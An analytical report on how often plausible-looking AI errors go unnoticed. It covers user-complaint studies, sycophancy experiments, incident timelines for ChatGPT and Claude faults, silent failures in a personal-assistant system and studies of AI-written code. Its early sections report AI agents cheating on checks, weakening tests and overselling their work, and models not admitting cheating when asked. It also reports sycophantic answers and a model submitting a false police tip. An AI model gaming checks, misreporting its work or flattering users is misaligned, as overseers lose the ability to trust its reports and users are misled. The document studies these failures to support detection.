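
Greenblatt's forecasts run until April 2027, and the early evidence on easily noticed problems is encouraging. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 within days of his post, and one commenter found it less likely to leave a task partly done. But a heavy user of OpenAI's models commented on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that GPT-5.2 was an improvement, GPT-5.3 was much worse, GPT-5.4 was a bit better and GPT-5.5 was worse again.

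The problem doesn't seem to be limited to Greenblatt's work, though somebody eventually noticed it in all of the following cases. Rogero reports that the research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found high rates of overselling and of agents weakening the checks on their work. In nearly 2% of the transcripts, the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a 2026 post, collects more than 3,000 examples of AI systems cheating in real use, some of which cost their users thousands of dollars.

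Most systematic tests measure cheating, in which a model satisfies a check without properly doing the task. This is only one source of plausible-looking errors, but it is close to what Greenblatt saw. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that across 25 scenarios tested by the security startup Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while models from several other companies had double-digit rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, the next best model 39%, and Google's Gemini 75%. The low rates suggest that developers can greatly reduce the kinds of cheating that researchers know how to detect, although many haven't yet done so.

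A lower error rate may not mean less harm. *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for its Mythos Preview model, notes that the model reportedly makes fewer mistakes than its predecessors, but that people will probably give it more responsibility because it is more capable. A study by Britain's AI Security Institute found that more capable models weren't more likely to cheat, but CyberScoop notes that the problem could get worse even at a constant rate if newer models learn to cheat more effectively.

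The same study casts doubt on whether asking a model about problems will reliably reveal them. Greenblatt's models usually admitted a problem when he asked about it directly. But the institute (AISI) found that models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models in the study cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Those tests involved cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, so the results may be a poor guide to how candidly a model would discuss an unfinished report.

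None of this shows what is happening to the errors that researchers can't detect. Optimists and doubters both expect measured cheating to fall, optimists because feedback works and doubters because developers fix visible problems first. In *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, a discussion from August 2026, one participant suspected that such problems were simply "much harder to spot" in Anthropic's models, and noted that it was unclear how directly the company trained against the visible behaviour. Testing that suspicion would require experts to take a random sample of work that customers had accepted without complaint and check it for much longer than the customers did.

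### The facts in dispute

The two camps agree that companies fix many of the errors people notice and that some errors escape. They disagree about these questions.

1. How often do people recognise a wrong output, and how often do they report it? The optimists' argument from volume needs only a small chance of a report, but doubters think that for some error classes the chance is practically zero.
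2. Do tests and monitoring catch the errors that users miss, or mainly the ones that users would have noticed anyway?
3. How long is the detection lag when harm is rare, delayed or spread thinly, and how much damage builds up before anyone can act?
4. Do customers, courts and insurers make errors expensive for the companies that could have prevented them?
5. When people discover an error, can they tell that it came from an AI system, and from which one?
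6. How much important work never receives a clear verdict? An employer doesn't find out how a rejected applicant would have performed, and experts can disagree for years about whether a piece of research or advice was sound.
7. Will better models expose old errors faster than they introduce new ones that nobody can see?

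## Whether users notice errors and complain

The person who asked is usually the first who could notice that an answer is wrong. But people often ask an AI about things they don't know, which makes them poor judges of the reply. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (March 2026), Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof of the company Bigspin AI report that in most failed conversations, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong.

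Potts and Sudhof used data from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT and in exchange let researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof took the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit requests, and randomly sampled 100,000 of the rest.

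### AI models as judges

Checking a single conversation could take a lot of research, because users asked about topics from complex code to obscure pop culture. Potts and Sudhof therefore used AI models as judges. First, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each noted which of 63 signals a conversation contained, such as a factual error or a user correcting the AI. Opus 4.6 then read a short report of those signals, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether the AI had failed and whether the user had reacted.

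In a test on 10,000 conversations, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reached the same verdict 94% of the time when they worked from the signal reports. When they read the raw conversations, they agreed 86% of the time, and in 22% of cases they disagreed about whether there had been any failure. The lower agreement rate probably better reflects how clear-cut the failures were, since two readers of the same summary tend to agree.

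The models also agreed more about what users did than about whether the AI was wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.70 on whether the user had corrected the AI but only 0.49 on whether the AI had made a factual error. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove them right, because two models can share a misconception. Potts and Sudhof argue that the models were reliable judges because they were far more capable than the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models they were judging. That seems reasonable for broad patterns, which were Potts and Sudhof's main concern, but the exact percentages deserve less trust.

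### What the users did

The judges found a failure in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations. In 7,632 of these (12%), the failure was visible, meaning the user complained, corrected the AI, repeated the request or otherwise reacted. In 49,368 (79%), it was invisible. The other 5,557 (9%) were mixed, because the user reacted to one problem and missed another.

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a company relying on overt signs of trouble would catch just 12% of failures. This slightly understates the value of complaints. The mixed conversations also contain a reaction, so the company would have some reason to look at 21% of the failed conversations, although it might then fix only the problem the user mentioned.

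They sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation could show several. Three types were each more common than visible failure:

- In a "confidence trap", the AI states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. The AI often supplies specific details and real-sounding sources.
- In a "silent mismatch", the AI gives a competent answer to a different question from the one the user meant, and the user doesn't point this out.
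- In a "walkaway", the conversation stops with the user's problem unsolved and no complaint.

The confidence trap, in which a plausible-looking error convinces the user, is close to the subject of this report. The walkaway, the most common type, is much more ambiguous because it would include a user who saw at once that an answer was useless and closed the window without telling anyone. The result for the developer is the same, but that user isn't relying on a wrong answer.

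### What silence can mean

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. These conversations have no later message in which the user could object, so almost any failure in them would count as invisible. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79% to 50%.

Their figures suggest that one-message conversations account for most of the invisible failures, though they deny this. Nearly all of the 13,189 visible and mixed failures must come from longer conversations, because users could react there. If half of the failures in longer conversations are invisible, those conversations contain about 13,000 invisible failures. That leaves roughly 36,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures, or nearly three quarters, in one-message conversations.

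The 50% figure is therefore more useful. These users had shown they were willing to keep talking, yet about half of the failures drew no reaction. This doesn't mean that half of the users were fooled, since some failures will have come in the AI's last answer.

A chat log also ends before most downstream feedback begins. Someone who pastes a faulty formula into a spreadsheet may discover the problem ten minutes later and fix it by hand without returning to the conversation, while someone who gets a wrong answer about a drug dose or a tenancy law may never find out. The log looks the same in both cases, so the study can't measure how many invisible failures users never discovered.

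### The test on newer models

The WildChat answers came from models that are now very old. To see whether the pattern still held, Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the requests from 2,000 one-message conversations. The failure rate was 41.7% for the original answers and under 10% for the newer models. The vast majority of the newer models' failures were again invisible.

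The second result provides almost no information about users, because no user saw the new answers. "Invisible" can mean only that the user's message, written years before the answer existed, contained no complaint about it. The result would have been the same even if those users could have spotted every error.

The fall in the failure rate is real progress, but it may be smaller than it looks. Opus 4.6 was now judging its own answers and those of similarly capable models, and a judge may well miss mistakes it would make itself.

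Among the signals behind the verdicts, drifting off topic, which users can easily see, occurred in 74 of the 2,000 original answers and none of Sonnet's. The number of answers with an unstated assumption fell only from 316 to 199. This fits the selection effect, in which developers remove noticeable faults first, although two signals from one comparison are weak evidence for it.

### Which users react

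Some users are much better than others at catching failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, studied about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and had an AI model rate how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot. After removing two unusual clusters of near-identical prompts, they found failures in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. The most skilled users attempted harder tasks, but 59% of the failures in their conversations were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled.

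The method creates part of this gap. One AI model rated skill and others looked for reactions, but all used the same conversations, and questioning the AI's answers counted as skill. A user who objected to an error would therefore tend to get a higher rating. Potts and Sudhof also measured skill with AI, not knowledge of the topic, so a doctor who rarely uses chatbots might score badly and still catch a wrong dose.

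Their statistical model still linked users' skill to the visibility of failures after accounting for conversation length and task complexity. It also found that failures were less visible on more complex tasks, which are common in important work. Optimists argue that with enough users, a skilled few will report an error, but this works only if those few ask the same kinds of questions as everyone else. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* found visible failures most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and can run the result. Their complaints won't reveal much about errors in other areas, such as tenancy advice.

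### The flattering GPT-4o update

Complaints have exposed some serious faults quickly. By 27 April 2025, about three days after the release of a GPT-4o update began, early use and user feedback had made it clear that the update was sycophantic. Fully fixing the problem took about two more days.

OpenAI's usual tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had told the people testing the model by hand to look for it. Some of those testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

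The small user trial is the hardest failure to explain, since the people who seemed to like the update in the trial were presumably much like those who objected to it a few days later. The trial may have measured averages, such as the share of thumbs-up ratings, which would hardly change if a few people found the flattery disturbing. But if only one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users objected, that would be 5,000 people.

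### Two rounds of complaints about Claude

Anthropic's 2025 bugs took longer to find. On 5 August a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. Users started complaining that month, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but the company didn't immediately connect them to the traffic change.

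By then there were two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes stopped a model from choosing the most probable next word. Because the three bugs affected different users in different ways, the complaints contradicted one another. Anthropic's tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users hadn't reported. A complaint could therefore give engineers an example to examine, as well as alert them to a problem. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, records fixes for all the known causes by 12 September, although the routing fix didn't reach every outside platform until the 18th.

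The closest 2026 case is Claude Code's decline that spring. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the tool's default amount of reasoning because long waits were making it appear frozen. Users soon reported that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to find, but most people kept the lower default, and the company restored the higher level on 7 April. Users noticed the problem early, and most of the delay in fixing it came from Anthropic's belief that slightly worse answers were worth the shorter wait.

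The second fault was the bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning. Two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff, and confirming the cause took over a week. The third was an instruction, introduced on 16 April, to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and found a 3% drop in performance. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

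LeadDev reports that one user who complained, Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 of the tool's actions, and concluded that Claude had gone from reading files before it acted to editing them straight away. According to Fortune (2026), several power users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

| Fault | Went live | Recognised | Repaired | Days from release to repair |
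|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | 29 April | 4–5 |
| Claude: requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Late August to early September | 4 September; all platforms by 18 September | 30–44 |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: faulty word choice | 25–26 August 2025 | By 4 September | 4–12 September | 9–18 |
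| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Users soon after release | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | By 10 April | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: short answers | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April | 4 |

These lags are short compared with the ones that worry doubters, but the sample includes only faults that somebody found. Developers who had accepted bad code from Claude Code in March still had that code after the tool was repaired. Fortune notes that cybersecurity professionals had warned of dangerously degraded code.

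### Complaints without a known cause

Widespread complaints don't always reveal a fault. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* describes a poll by the technology site Android Authority in which more than 60% of some 1,200 voters said that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Nearly a fifth had noticed no decline, and 14.6% couldn't tell. The voters chose to take part, so they may not be typical users, and the poll didn't measure the quality of Gemini's answers.

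There are several possible explanations. Gemini can select a model automatically based on the difficulty of the request, and paying users who reach certain limits can continue with a less capable one. Some users suspected that Google was saving on computing power, but nobody had produced evidence. Expectations may also have risen as rival products improved. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in August 2025. Investigating every complaint would waste a great deal of a company's effort, but waiting for a clear pattern lets real faults last longer.

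### Errors that users can recognise

Most of the faults people complained about were changes for the worse. A programmer who had used Claude Code for months could compare this week's work with last month's, even without knowing exactly what was wrong with any one answer. Users can't make that comparison if the model has made the same error since its first release, as when a chatbot has always misstated the notice period for a certain kind of lease.

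Other faults are visible in the answer itself and take no expertise to notice, such as Thai characters in an English sentence or an assistant that praises everything. Zimo's *Korisnici bijesni nakon novog ažuriranja ChatGPT-a* reports that users quickly complained that GPT-5.2's writing was clumsy and hard to read, and that Sam Altman conceded the point, explaining that OpenAI had concentrated on reasoning, programming and engineering. Most readers can judge a paragraph's style much faster than its reasoning, which they may not be able to judge at all.

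Users can recognise an error when it contradicts something they already know or when they try the answer and it promptly fails. This often happens in everyday programming and with questions about their own field. But a missing clause in a contract or a false date in a history summary looks fine to anyone who doesn't know better. Some people notice the harm but can't get anyone to believe them, as has happened when institutions trusted a computer's decision over the person it affected.

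### Why a satisfied user is weak evidence

How much we learn from users' satisfaction depends on how differently they react to right and wrong answers. Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, and that users are satisfied with 90% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. About 9% of satisfied users still have a wrong answer, so we learn very little from their satisfaction. If the wrong answers were programs that crashed and satisfied only 5% of users, the figure would be about 0.6%. If the wrong answers were flattering enough to satisfy 95% of users, a satisfied user would be slightly more likely than average to have a wrong one.

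Experiments suggest that the flattering case is realistic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that participants rated a flattering AI's responses 9% higher in quality than a less flattering one's, and said they were 13% more likely to use the flattering AI again for similar questions.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for one told to put agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or get feedback on their emails. They rated the accurate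 version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the version with no special instructions and the one told to agree.

The study shows that the same behaviour that makes an assistant more accurate under pressure can lower its approval. It doesn't show that participants overlooked errors, because they weren't rating the factual answers used to score accuracy. It also suggests that the GPT-4o episode led to the removal of only the most noticeable flattery. A year later, a newer OpenAI model with no special instructions still often abandoned correct answers when a user pushed back, and people liked it reasonably well.

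Users can also approve of a response before they see its consequences. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind occurring in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some users had sent personal messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes a similar delay among ChatGPT users, some of whom lost faith in their own work when they realised that their confidence in it had rested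 on flattery. If these people had rated the original chat when it ended, they would have appeared satisfied.

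## Whether tests and production monitoring catch errors

Feedback should work best in software, because developers can run a program as often as they like, compare its output with known answers and watch it in use, without waiting for a user to complain. They also keep a record of every change, which helps them find the one that caused a fault and undo it. If plausible-looking errors can last for weeks in software, they can probably last longer in work that nobody can rerun, such as drafting contracts.

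### Tests that share the programmer's mistake

A test checks whether code does what the person who wrote the test thinks it should do, and that person may be wrong. Suppose a programmer believes that all of a company's listed prices include tax, when some don't. The programmer writes an invoice function that never adds tax, and a test that expects no added tax. The test will pass every time it is run, even though some invoices are too low.

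Having someone else write the tests helps catch a programmer's wrong assumption, provided that person doesn't share it. Suppose 2% of functions rest on a wrong assumption. If an independent tester shares the assumption one time in ten, 0.2% of all functions pass their tests despite the error. If the programmer also writes the tests, and repeats the assumption nine times in ten, 1.8% do. When one AI model writes both the code and the tests, the share is probably closer to 1.8%.

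The personal-assistant system that Wu studied had several errors of this kind. One function looked for a file in three places, but the deployment process put it in a fourth. The tests passed because they used a file layout based on the same mistake. In production, the function couldn't find the file, so it switched to a mode without filtering and stayed in it for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the message.

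A test can also pass because it does nothing. Wu's system had 67 checks whose code was stored in a field that the checking program didn't read. For months, the program ran an empty instruction for each check and reported success. Wu found the problem when a new check still passed after Wu had deliberately broken something to test it.

### Twenty-two silent failures

Wu's system runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac. By June 2026 it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks that it was set up and behaving as intended. All of these kept passing during most of the 22 incidents between April and June.

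The shortest incident lasted 13 hours. It began when the agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name the software reserved for a control signal. From then on, the model answered every message with a short code meaning that nothing needed attention, and the messaging software removed the code before delivery. The user got no replies, although each component was working as designed. In the longest incident, which lasted 60 days, backups to an external drive failed because macOS denied the backup job access. macOS also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. How long a fault lasted had little to do with how complicated the code was. The longest-lasting faults arose in the connections between components, which no test covered.

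About 70% of the incidents came to light because a person read the system's output and something seemed wrong, such as a digest that looked shallow. Unit tests found almost none. Both results partly reflect the sample, because Wu included only failures that the automated checks had missed. The automated rules had also prevented none of the 15 incidents Wu reviewed, but any incident they had prevented would not have been in the sample. The study shows that thousands of checks still left plenty of errors for a person to find, but not whether the checks caught half of all errors or 99% of them.

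In 12 of the 15 incidents, the fault was missed because the rules didn't cover that kind of fault, so applying them more diligently would not have helped.

The rules Wu added afterwards blocked most repeats, but fixes worked better when Wu applied them more widely. Wu once repaired a script that lacked a necessary line of code, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same omission into eight other scripts. When Wu wrote a scanner that searched all the code for a type of fault, that type had no recorded repeats. This supports the optimists' claim that finding one error can lead to a fix for its whole class, but somebody had to find the first error without help from the rules.

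### How an error page became a news analysis

Each night, a job in Wu's system has a language model pick out noteworthy signals from about 290 notes, and then has a model find themes that connect them. The invented crisis at Hugging Face began with one malformed character during one of these runs.

1. Some text that the system had copied from the web contained a character that the program couldn't encode, so the program sent out an incomplete request.
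2. The component that received the request rejected it and returned an error message.
3. A logging function printed the error message to the channel that the script used for results. The script saved it as though it were a signal from the notes.
4. The model that was supposed to find themes received a collection of error messages. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", presumably because text full of error codes often concerns trouble at some platform.
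5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The most important fix, sending log messages to a separate channel, took three characters of code. A conventional program that expected numbers would probably have crashed when it received an error message. A language model accepts almost any text and usually produces something readable, so the job kept running despite the fault. A test could have checked the saved signals for error messages, but only if someone had thought to write one.

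A reader can easily check whether a well-known company is in crisis. But if the error messages had replaced only a few of the signals, the summary of the day's notes might have been only slightly worse, and a reader would have had much less reason to doubt it.

The 70% figure probably overstates how much a typical user would find, because Wu designed and runs the system and set aside half an hour a week to read the output critically. Another digest announced the public release of a version of Wu's own software that existed only in an internal record of changes, and few other people could have known this was false. Wu also wrote the study, with Claude helping to investigate the incidents and draft the paper, and nobody independent checked how they classified the failures. The study leaves out failures that were still hidden when it ended.

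Wu tried to automate part of this reading by having a language model criticise the previous day's output. The model found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also wrongly flagged a text as cut off.

### When every measurement looks normal

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines this problem in general terms. A system suffers from evaluation blindness if it is failing while every measurement looks as it would in a healthy system. The blindness is incidental if a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it, and structural if no check on the available signals could reveal the failure.

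Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a one-line bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. The bug made the library calculate some changes to the model wrongly. Developers usually judge training by whether a number called the loss goes down, and it went down as normal. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification. Similarly, no number of extra tests would expose the invoice error unless someone went back to the company's price rules.

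Bajaj classified 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent. The incidents came from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts, which mostly cover failures that caused enough trouble for someone to write about them, so the figure is a poor guide to how common silent failures are. Bajaj also judged most of the failures in three of the study's six categories to be incidental, so many blind spots may be fairly easy to remove once somebody knows about them.

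### What survives in AI-written code

Public code repositories offer a much larger sample than one person's assistant. Researchers can identify some AI-written changes by the traces that coding tools leave in the record, then follow what happens to that code. A recorded change is called a commit. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to a project, and merging it means accepting it.

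Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,579 commits by five AI coding tools in 6,299 repositories. They checked the files before and after each commit with static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. If a new problem appeared on a line that the commit had changed, they counted it as introduced by the AI. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the latest version of the project.

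Most of the issues that the AI tools introduced were minor. 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it wrong. Another 6.0% were correctness problems and 4.7% were security problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues by hand and found that about 14% weren't real issues.

A free program found every one of these issues, so the 22.7% doesn't measure how many errors escape detection. Some developers may have seen the warnings and decided that an unused variable didn't matter. But an issue also counted as resolved if someone deleted or rewrote the file for an unrelated reason, so the figure overstates how often people deliberately repaired issues. Liu and colleagues had no comparable sample of human code, so their results don't show whether issues in AI-written code last unusually long.

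Old issues were about as likely to survive as new ones. Of those introduced more than nine months earlier, 22.8% remained, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. If developers found and removed issues at a steady rate, a smaller share of the old ones should remain. Developers seem to remove many issues early and leave the rest, although the older issues also came from older tools and partly from different projects.

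The most common code smell, found in 41,374 places in the AI-written code, was overly broad error handling, which catches every kind of failure instead of only the expected ones. In the popular archiving program ArchiveBox, for example, Claude Code wrote code that tried to load a file and, if anything went wrong, continued without a message. The maintainers fixed it within hours. Code like this can hide other errors by removing the message that would have revealed them.

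Even an error that causes a crash can last a while, because the crash happens only when somebody runs the faulty part of the program. In Firecrawl, another popular open-source project, the AI agent Devin added a reference to a variable that didn't exist. The affected function would fail whenever anyone used it, yet the error went unfixed for 42 days.

### Do people fix AI code more often than human code?

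Several studies compare AI code with human code, and their results conflict. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a specific problem introduced by an earlier one. Within the same repositories, the odds of such a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for AI pull requests as for human ones. Half of the fixes found in those 30 days came within the first week, which gives some support to the view that feedback is quick. But the researchers followed each pull request for only 30 days, so they couldn't see slower fixes.

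*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories for up to about a year. AI-written and human-written lines were about equally likely to change overall, but AI-written lines had a 49% higher rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from AI agents with the same number from people. The AI pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely, though most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

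*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for signs of AI use. In projects that used Claude Code, developers reverted (undid) its commits less often than human ones. Results for other tools varied.

| Study | What it counted | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull requests with a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
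| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Claude Code commits later reverted | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | OpenHands commits later reverted | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Aider commits later reverted | 0.17% | 0.90% |

For each bug fix made by a person, Khosravani and Mockus also looked at the previous commit to the same file. If AI writes 30% of a project's commits and those commits are as buggy as everyone else's, an AI commit should come just before a human bug fix about 30% of the time. Claude Code's commits did so only a third as often as their share of all commits would predict, and those from OpenHands and Aider also did so less often than expected.

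There are several problems with treating this as strong evidence that AI code has fewer bugs. The researchers call it their weakest measure of quality, because their data lacked many recent commits and they often misidentified the previous commit. The measure also leaves out bugs that an AI fixed, and in Xia and Miller's data, close to half of the bug fixes to AI-written lines came from AI commits. Finally, AI agents and people may tend to work on different files. If so, even a buggy AI commit would seldom come just before a human bug fix.

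### How the method can decide the result

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on the researchers' choices. They compared how soon later commits changed 854,139 lines that AI agents and people had added to 215 repositories. They ran 88 defensible versions of the analysis on the same code.

For Devin's code, the result depended heavily on the method of analysis. The code seemed to last slightly longer than human code when every line counted equally, but it seemed to change sooner when every pull request counted equally. The line-based result was higher because a single pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and later commits changed few of them.

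The results depended even more on whether each line of code counted as independent evidence. When it did, Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across repositories. But one commit can rewrite a whole file, so 500 changed lines may reflect a single event. Once Rahman and colleagues accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together, Devin's code still changed significantly sooner in only 3 of the 22 analyses.

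They also applied the designs of five earlier studies to their own data, and found that a single choice could change each result. With Xia and Miller's design, AI code received less corrective work than human code when they identified corrective commits with simple keyword rules, and more when they used language models. Neither difference was significant. Xia and Miller's own labelling method had agreed closely with a person's labels in a check of 100 commits, much more closely than these keyword rules did, so their result may be more reliable than the comparison suggests.

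Some findings barely depended on the method. Code from agents supervised by a developer, most of it written by GitHub Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in nearly every analysis. Rahman and colleagues corrected for labelling errors and found that roughly one in four changes fixed a defect, whether an AI or a person had written the original code. People made 87.7% of the later commits that changed AI-written code. A very large difference between AI and human code therefore seems unlikely, at least for the tools of 2025, but a moderate difference in either direction is still quite possible.

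### Good code or little scrutiny?

Even a perfectly measured revert rate would not show how often commits are faulty, because developers revert a faulty commit only if someone notices the fault and decides to undo the whole commit instead of patching it. AI commits could therefore be reverted less often than human commits even if more of them were faulty. In the projects that used Claude Code, the revert rate was 1.6% for human commits and 1.1% for Claude Code's. Those rates would result if 3.2% of the human commits were faulty and developers noticed and reverted half of them, while 4.4% of Claude Code's were faulty and developers noticed and reverted only a quarter.

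Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of AI agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, which is some reason to suspect less scrutiny. But someone may have read the code without leaving a comment, and low-risk changes may not need a review.

A high fix rate is also ambiguous, since a project that fixes a lot of AI code may have bad AI code or careful developers. Xia and Miller found that in projects that merged more pull requests without review, AI-written lines tended to change sooner relative to human ones. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of unreviewed merges was associated with a rise of about 6% in this relative rate. Perhaps these projects skip review and make repairs after merging, which would suggest that unreviewed errors do surface, but later. However, the measure includes every kind of change, not just repairs, and the project characteristics they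 tested explained, in total, only about 6% of the variation between projects.

Automated scanning is a partial solution because it applies the same checks to AI and human code. When Xia and Miller ran a security analyser on both, AI commits introduced 14% more security warnings per line of code than human commits, and 51% more of the most serious kind. Yet there was no clear difference in how often developers later made security fixes to the two kinds of code.

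One would expect this if many security faults stay hidden after merging, but it isn't proof. Some of the warnings will be false alarms, and the estimate for security fixes was imprecise. AI code might have received anywhere from 18% fewer to 75% more of them. Still, this evidence gives more reason to suspect hidden errors than the revert rates give to rule them out.

### Two failures in live use

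Monitoring works well when a failure stops something that people are measuring. In March 2026 Amazon's online shop suffered a series of outages, one of which lasted nearly six hours. A shop that can't take orders loses money, so the company will notice. It was harder to work out whether AI was to blame. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing listed AI-assisted code changes among the contributing factors, but Amazon disputed how large a part AI had played. If a faulty change had overcharged a few customers by small amounts, sales would have looked normal and the error could have lasted much longer.

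The other failure did not stop anything. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the incident in an October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

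The tip was marked as spam, which limited the harm but probably also made the error harder to discover. If detectives had followed it up, they might have contacted the sender or found that the details were false. Anthropic was running the model and presumably had a record of what it did, but the record would reveal the error only if someone read it or had set up a check for that kind of action. The two months include both finding and reporting the tip, so detection may have taken less time.

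## How delay, rarity and thinly spread harm affect discovery

The Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip after two months, and users exposed most of the known faults in ChatGPT and Claude faster than that. Errors can stay hidden much longer if they are rare, if they do slight harm to many people, or if their effects take years to appear. The calculations below give a rough idea of how much longer, using illustrative numbers except where a source supplied them.

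### Waiting for a usable report

A report helps a supplier only if a user recognises the error, bothers to report it, and gives the supplier enough information to link it to a cause. The expected wait for the first such report, in days, is

If the rates stay constant, the average number of days until an error is reported and linked to its cause is 1 / (uses per day × error rate × chance of recognition × chance of reporting × chance of linking the report to the cause).

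Suppose people use a system 100,000 times a day and one answer in 10,000 contains a certain error, which makes 10 wrong answers a day. Suppose also that users recognise one in ten of them and report one in 20 of those they recognise, and that the supplier can link one report in five to its cause. One wrong answer in 1,000 then leads to a usable report. The expected wait for the first usable report is 100 days, during which the system gives 1,000 wrong answers. There is about a 5% chance that no usable report arrives in the first 300 days.

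If the supplier needs five linked reports before it acts, the expected wait is 500 days and 5,000 wrong answers.

Making the error rarer doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers that go out before the first report. If the error rate halves, the wait doubles to 200 days and the total is still 1,000. Higher use shortens the wait but also leaves the total unchanged. Only the last three factors affect the total.

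Doubling any one of those three halves the wait, so the best one to improve is whichever costs least to double.

| Change | Expected wait | Wrong answers before the first usable report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 1,000 |
| Users recognise one error in five, up from one in ten | 50 days | 500 |
| Supplier links four reports in five, up from one in five | 25 days | 250 |
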